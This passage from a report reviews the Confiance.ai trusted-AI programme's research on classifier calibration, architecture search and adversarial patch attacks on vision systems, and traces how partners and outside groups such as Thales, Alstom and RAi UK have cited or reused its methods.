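However, some of the rejected pictures clearly showed dogs, which is good reason to suspect a weakness. The natural next step is to photograph real dogs in a sample of the worst and best combinations and check whether the accuracies rank in the same order as they did on the generated images. If they do, generated images can guide expensive data collection. Good scores on generated images alone would still be weak evidence of safety, because the generator does not cover everything a camera will capture.

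### Making confidence match accuracy

Even if engineers cannot list every condition in which a classifier fails, they can use its confidence score to flag predictions that are likely to be wrong. A system could then hand those cases to a person. This works only if the score matches how often the classifier is right.

For example, if a classifier gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 800 are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 percentage points. An engineer relying on that confidence would expect 100 errors, when there are actually 200.

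The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Analysts sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (*nᵦ* / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *nᵦ* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose the same classifier also gives 1,000 answers at 60% confidence, of which 650 are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 7.5%. This is larger than the 2.5-point difference between average confidence (75%) and overall accuracy (72.5%) because the ECE averages the absolute gaps, so overconfidence in one group doesn't cancel underconfidence in the other.

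Engineers can correct the confidence after training, using a separate set of labelled examples. One method, histogram binning, would replace 90% with 80% in the first group. The 200 wrong answers would remain wrong, but the confidence would match the share of answers that are right.

Many such methods were designed for yes-or-no classifiers and work poorly with many classes. The standard adaptation uses a separate yes-or-no question for each class, such as "Is it a spaniel?" or "Is it a bus?" With 1,000 classes and 25,000 calibration images, each question has only 25 positive examples. Correcting each class separately can also change which class scores highest and so lower accuracy.

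*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) replaces these thousand questions with the single question of whether the classifier's top answer is right. If the classifier is 80% accurate, the same 25,000 images provide 20,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples. With histogram binning, this method adjusts the confidence only after the classifier has chosen its answer, so the accuracy stays the same.

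It also improves temperature scaling, which divides all the classifier's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. The standard method chooses that number by rewarding a higher probability for the true class, which lowers confidence in wrong answers only indirectly. Using the single question instead penalises confident wrong answers directly.

The researchers tested image and text classifiers and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. The table gives the ECE (in per cent, lower is better) for some of the image classifiers.

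| Classifier family and number of classes | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling: usual / new | Histogram binning: usual / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 1,000 | 15.26 | 2.65 / 1.89 | 7.49 / 0.55 |
| ViT, 1,000 | 4.40 | 4.09 / 2.96 | 6.59 / 0.52 |
| CLIP, 1,000 | 1.96 | 1.89 / 1.82 | 7.16 / 0.80 |
| ViT, 10,450 | 6.27 | 8.92 / 6.55 | 7.89 / 0.12 |

In three of the four rows, the usual form of histogram binning made calibration worse, while the new form brought the error below 1% in all four. A competing method, I-Max, did slightly better on CLIP, at 0.72%, but ran out of memory with 10,450 classes. The new form helped less on problems with ten classes or fewer, which include many industrial inspections.

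Most of the ImageNet classifiers were underconfident, unlike the example above. An underconfident classifier refers too many correctly classified cases to a person. This makes the system less useful, and people may start to ignore its referrals.

A classifier with a low ECE can still be dangerously overconfident about one class. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, 900 of them "car" and 100 "pedestrian", and that 750 of the "car" answers and 50 of the "pedestrian" answers are right. Overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the confidence, but the confidence for pedestrians is 30 points too high. According to the paper, its method is unlikely to improve calibration class by class.

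The calibration and test images also came from random splits of the same data, so the experiments do not show that a correction learned in daylight still holds in fog. Engineers could find out by measuring the ECE separately for each combination of weather, location and time, as the dog experiment suggests.

### Ouertatani: designing small networks automatically

A neural network in a car or camera has to run quickly on limited hardware. Its architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of its layers, affects both speed and accuracy. There are too many possible architectures to train them all. In *Efficient Deep Neural Architecture Search via Bayesian Optimization*, Ouertatani (2024) searched among them using the same principle as the dog experiment. He and Le Coz were colleagues at IRT SystemX, and that experiment combined their two subjects.

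Six small networks predict the accuracy of candidate architectures, and the search uses their predictions to choose which candidates to train. Ouertatani reduced the computation this requires in two ways. He first trained the predictors on properties that are quick to compute, such as a candidate's number of parameters and its running time. He then combined a few full training runs of 200 passes through the data with many short runs of 12 passes.

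On standard benchmarks for architecture search, the method was 100 times faster than random search and up to 50% faster than leading alternatives. In *Accelerated NAS via pretrained ensembles and multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Ouertatani, Maxim and colleagues (2024) also applied it to a search space they had designed. After 70 evaluations, it found an architecture that was better than their baseline.

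The thesis then searched among 10,560 designs for self-attention, the operation that lets a network relate distant parts of an image. After about 80 evaluations, the search produced a family of networks called SnapFormer. The S version reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.5% for the existing SwiftFormer-S, with almost the same running time. It has more parameters than SwiftFormer-S (7.86 million against 6.09 million), which is a disadvantage where memory is scarce.

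Ouertatani intended these networks for mobile use, but the thesis's speed tests ran on an A100, a data-centre processor, with 64 images at a time. A camera usually has a much weaker chip and handles images one by one, so the ranking could change. The search optimised accuracy at a fixed speed and did not measure trustworthiness. Ouertatani proposed adding robustness or explainability as objectives, which would link the work more closely to the attributes in the programme's papers on measurement.

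### Labarbarie: how serious patch attacks are

An adversarial patch is a textured object placed in a scene to make a vision system misread the scene. For instance, a patch on a stop sign might make a network classify the sign as a speed limit sign. Researchers have published many such attacks, often assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the network. Labarbarie asked whether a patch could disrupt a physical system that the attacker knows nothing about.

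According to the summary in ONERA's collection, he proposed two conditions for calling a patch attack critical. The attack has to survive physical changes, such as going from a digital image to an object in front of a camera, and transfer to networks the attacker did not use to design it. Earlier research had made progress on the first condition, but transfer remained weak.

Labarbarie developed a patch that misled several image classifiers and also worked in the physical world. His method compares the statistical distribution of image features across many pictures. The result is stronger evidence than one obtained on digital images alone, and it means that keeping a classifier's design secret is not a sufficient defence.

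Labarbarie reached the opposite conclusion about object detectors, which locate objects in a scene as well as naming them and are often used in physical systems. Some published patches supposedly make an object invisible to a detector. He found several faults in how researchers had evaluated these patches and introduced a test that checks whether the detector still correctly detects the targeted object. The published patches failed to hide the objects in this test.

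This supports a doubt from earlier in his thesis work. *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* had questioned how serious such attacks were, because nobody had demonstrated a physically robust one under realistic conditions, with limited knowledge of the target. But the finding applies only to the patches he tested, and a better attack could still succeed.

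More recent work suggests that evaluation remains a problem. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, a study from CEA, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found that defences for detectors still lagged behind those for classifiers. They attributed this partly to the lack of a standard evaluation, which made it almost impossible to compare attacks or defences thoroughly. A company choosing a pedestrian detector therefore cannot rely on published attack or defence scores unless they come from the same test.

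## Who has cited the work and what has been built on it

Confiance.ai's own partners have made the most detailed use of its publications. Outside researchers seem to have taken less from them, usually borrowing an example or citing a paper as further reading. Citation indexes such as Google Scholar count both groups together and count a passing mention the same as the adoption of a method, so a paper's total is a poor guide to its influence unless one also knows who cited it and what they used.

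### Partners who build on their own work

Researchers in a programme cite one another. For example, the 2024 literature review of trustworthiness attributes repeats the four-step scoring method from the 2023 workshop paper. Such citations show that the work continued, but not that anyone outside the programme found it useful.

Praise from the programme's partners is also not independent. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), a paper on the trusted-AI strategy of the atomic energy commission CEA, describes Confiance.ai as particularly instrumental in building a common approach to AI in industry. CEA was one of the programme's research partners and had started its own work on trusted AI in 2018.

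The fullest reuse of the programme's work is *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a January 2026 white paper from Thales, which co-founded the programme. The paper, whose first author is Juliette Mattioli, cites the programme's last white paper and *An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs*, and takes its main diagram from the programme's online body of knowledge.

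That diagram shows development as a W, or two Vs in sequence. Engineers traditionally draw a single V, working down from requirements to detailed design and then back up through tests of the result. In the first V of the W, the team specifies, trains and tests the model on development computers. In the second, the team fits the model to the hardware that will run it, such as a processor in an aircraft, and tests it again. Thales cites a 2021 paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency for the W shape, so the programme should not get credit for the whole idea.

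Mattioli and her co-authors keep the operational design domain (ODD), the indicators for each attribute and the aggregation of scores. Their additions are more interesting:

- **Tests on the final hardware.** The programme's 2022 paper on engineering activities gave little detail on implementation. Thales's engineers rerun the original test data on the target hardware and add tests of memory, power consumption and worst-case running time. If a pedestrian detector finds 97% of pedestrians on a development computer but 94% in the car, this step should expose the loss.
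- **An ODD built from two directions.** Engineers derive it from the conditions in which the whole system will operate and also analyse the data they have. If the operating conditions include fog and the data do not, the mismatch is visible. This avoids the circularity of an ODD defined by the training data alone.
- **Other kinds of AI.** The lifecycle also covers symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and knowledge, and hybrids of symbolic AI and machine learning. Simple rule-based systems can follow existing certification standards, while complex reasoning systems need the new process.
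- **Checks during operation.** Monitors look for conditions outside the ODD and can switch the system to a backup. Thales expects to rely on these checks more as systems become more autonomous.

The paper also identifies a serious limit of the method, which is too slow for urgent updates. If an enemy camouflaged its tanks with vegetation overnight, a model that recognises tanks would need an update within hours or days. Thales considers it infeasible to repeat the full W for every such update and calls for research with the certification authorities on faster procedures. Until those exist, users who need an urgent update have to choose between an outdated model and one with incomplete safety evidence.

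The white paper is good evidence that a founding partner still wanted the programme's method more than a year after the funding ended. It does not report how any product built with the method performed.

### Readers outside the founding group

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, ask what would allow railways to use AI in safety-critical functions. They work for the train manufacturer Alstom, which was not one of the nine founders of Confiance.ai but may still have been among the nearly fifty partners the programme had by 2024.

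Their problem is similar to the programme's. At the highest railway safety level, a function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. They put the usual accuracy of AI models at 80 to 99%. A classifier that makes one decision a second and is right 99% of the time makes 36 mistakes an hour. Even if most of those are harmless, the rate is far above the railway limit.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues use an example from the programme to explain what an operational design domain (ODD) is. For a weld-inspection model, experts set limits on brightness, image rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and shifts in the part's position (up to 5 millimetres). These limits partly settle which disturbances are realistic, a question that the programme's first paper on the Renault welds left open.

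The Alstom team also refers readers, in one sentence, to three of the programme's publications for detailed definitions, including *An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs*. It takes its definitions of robustness, explainability and the ODD from published standards, and does not adopt the programme's indicators or scoring method.

Alstom's proposed workflow reverses the order of two of the programme's steps. The team defines the ODD after it has acquired "the right data", whereas Mattioli and her colleagues had used the ODD to decide what data to collect. A company that photographs track only in dry weather and then derives the ODD from those photographs will leave out rain, even though its trains run in it. The phrase "the right data" implies that the team already has some idea of the operating conditions, but in the programme's order, engineers write that idea down before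 they collect data.

*La sécurité à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle* (al-Aukla, 2024), a political science master's dissertation at UCLouvain in Belgium, uses Confiance.ai as a case study of how to establish trust in military AI. The introduction presents the programme as a defence initiative, which is too narrow, since its founders included Renault and Air Liquide. For the first description of the programme, al-Aukla cites a 2019 article, published two years before the programme began. The dissertation shows interest in Confiance.ai as French policy, but does not show that anyone has used its engineering methods.

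*Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024; University of Warwick repository) contains many ideas similar to those of Confiance.ai. It applies the ODD throughout the life of an AI system, calls for standard indicators and builds an argument that the system is trustworthy. None of its 106 references is a Confiance.ai publication.

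Stettinger and colleagues submitted their study in December 2023, when the programme's workshop papers from 2022 and 2023 were already available. They cite comparable European work, including an assessment catalogue led by Maximilian Poretschkin of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. But they took the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving, and they pair it with "behaviour competencies", which describe what a system can do within its domain. Alstom's researchers also say that work on ODDs came mainly from automated driving, so two teams that use the concept may have taken it from the same source without influencing each other.

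### The association and its British partner

The European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains the programme's methods and software. IRT SystemX launched the association to keep them in use and spread them. The association turns a French programme with an end date into a permanent European body and aims to propose content for future standards. It continues the programme's work and is not an example of adoption by an outsider. Its general manager, Nicolas Rebierre, appears under IRT SystemX in the participant list of a 2025 workshop.

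That workshop, held in London in April, led to *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Responsible AI UK, a £35 million public research programme, published with the association in November. The contributors included Rebierre, his colleague Karla Quintero and Bertrand Braunschweig, the former scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai. The publication directs readers to Confiance.ai's tool catalogue, HAL collection and last white paper, but its reading list includes none of the French programme's individual research papers.

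The contributors keep the ODD and credit it with significant progress in assessing conventional machine learning. They add subjects that got little attention in the programme's early work, such as public participation, legal liability and the position of small companies.

They also write that moving the approaches of Confiance.ai and similar projects into large-scale industrial practice remains a significant challenge. In their view, general toolkits often fail to meet the certification needs of particular sectors, and small companies struggle to pay for audits. They want to find out why companies do not use the tools and what would make them easier for product teams to use. Several of the people behind the programme contributed to the text, so these criticisms carry more weight than praise would.

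A mention by an institution can be weak evidence that a paper is being used. The ADR association, for example, lists *An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs* on its website with the abstract. This may help people find the paper, but it doesn't show that they use it.

### Use that citations miss

Citations can understate the use of Confiance.ai's work, because an engineer who installs a software library or follows an industrial guide has no particular reason to publish a paper about it. In a 2025 account of its AI research, IRT SystemX described several tools from the programme and where companies had tried or adopted them.

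| Tool | What it does | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralDE | Removes rain, snow and other visual noise from images | In production at Air Liquide |
| DQM | Measures data quality, such as how well the data cover the operating conditions | Part of the engineering methods of Naval Group and Valeo |
| DebiAI | Helps engineers explore data and find biases | Tested on use cases from Thales and Safran |
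| TADkit | Compares methods for finding anomalies in measurements over time | Applied to use cases from Air Liquide and Naval Group |

The most concrete case is Air Liquide's use of NeuralDE. The company counts stock kept outdoors using cameras and a model trained mainly on sunny daytime images. According to IRT SystemX, cleaning the images halved the counting error at night and brought accuracy above 98%. If the error is the share of wrong counts, it fell from under 4% to under 2%. SystemX does not give the number of images or the test conditions.

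Daily use in production is better evidence of a tool's usefulness than a citation, but this tool is one image-cleaning library, not the whole engineering method. The other tools may be further from routine use. SystemX's own architect rated TADkit at technology readiness level 3, an experimental proof of concept on the usual nine-point scale. All the companies in the table were also founders of the programme, so the table doesn't show whether there is demand elsewhere.

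The programme's work can also spread through training, which citations do not record. SystemX and the engineering school CentraleSupélec started a specialised master's course in trustworthy AI in September 2024, with 12 students in the first year. Some were already working on AI in industrial systems and could take the methods back to their employers.

Download figures are also hard to interpret. The programme deposited its last white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, in HAL on 25 September 2024. By 10 January 2025, HAL showed 107 views and 11 downloads, which is low for a summary of four years' work by more than 50 partners. But the programme also offered the paper on its own website, and RAi UK's reading list links there rather than to HAL. The 11 downloads are therefore a minimum, and the real readership could be many times larger.

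### Generative AI and the CSIA project

According to the abstract of *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, the programme did not address generative AI, although interest in it grew during the work. The abstract says some results still apply, and mentions image generation with diffusion models and a use case involving language. This is only partly true, because in Le Coz's experiment with pictures of dogs, a diffusion model produced the test images but the system under test was an ordinary classifier.

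Some of the programme's definitions do not transfer well to a chatbot. The 2023 definition of local robustness requires the same output whenever the input changes slightly. If an airport manager asks which flights were late last Tuesday, a chatbot can word the correct answer in many ways. Under this definition, a harmless change in the answer's wording would count as a failure, but a chatbot that repeated the same false list every time would pass. Engineers would need to compare the meaning of the answers and check the facts against flight records.

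The ODD is harder to define too. A few ranges can describe a weld camera's operating conditions, but a user can type anything into a chatbot. The RAi UK paper treats this as a general problem for certification, because nobody can predict all the uses of a general-purpose model. It also notes that language models state falsehoods and often answer when they should not.

In *Industrial and responsible AI* (26 June 2026), IRT SystemX announced a 48-month project called CSIA, or "Trust in AI Systems", to extend the method to generative and hybrid AI. The industrial partners are Naval Group, Octopize, Safenai, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales, and the academic partners are ONERA, Paris-Saclay University and SystemX. Only four of the nine founders of Confiance.ai are on this first list, though SystemX has left the project open to others.

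CSIA keeps the existing method and tools, and its partners plan to add tools for describing an ODD, stating a system's intended purpose, monitoring its uncertainty and anonymising data. They also want to cover hybrid systems, such as a neural network combined with a physical model, continuing work that Confiance.ai had left unfinished.

The partners will test the results on about ten industrial cases. One is a chatbot that answers questions about historical flight data. Another uses machine learning to help air traffic controllers sequence arrivals and departures and allocate runways. A third plans ship routes with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward.

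IRT SystemX wants the method to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and says the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect on 2 August 2027. The project will run until about the middle of 2030, so companies will need usable parts of it years before it ends. The flight-data chatbot may be a good place to start, because its subject is narrow and engineers can check many of its answers against the records.
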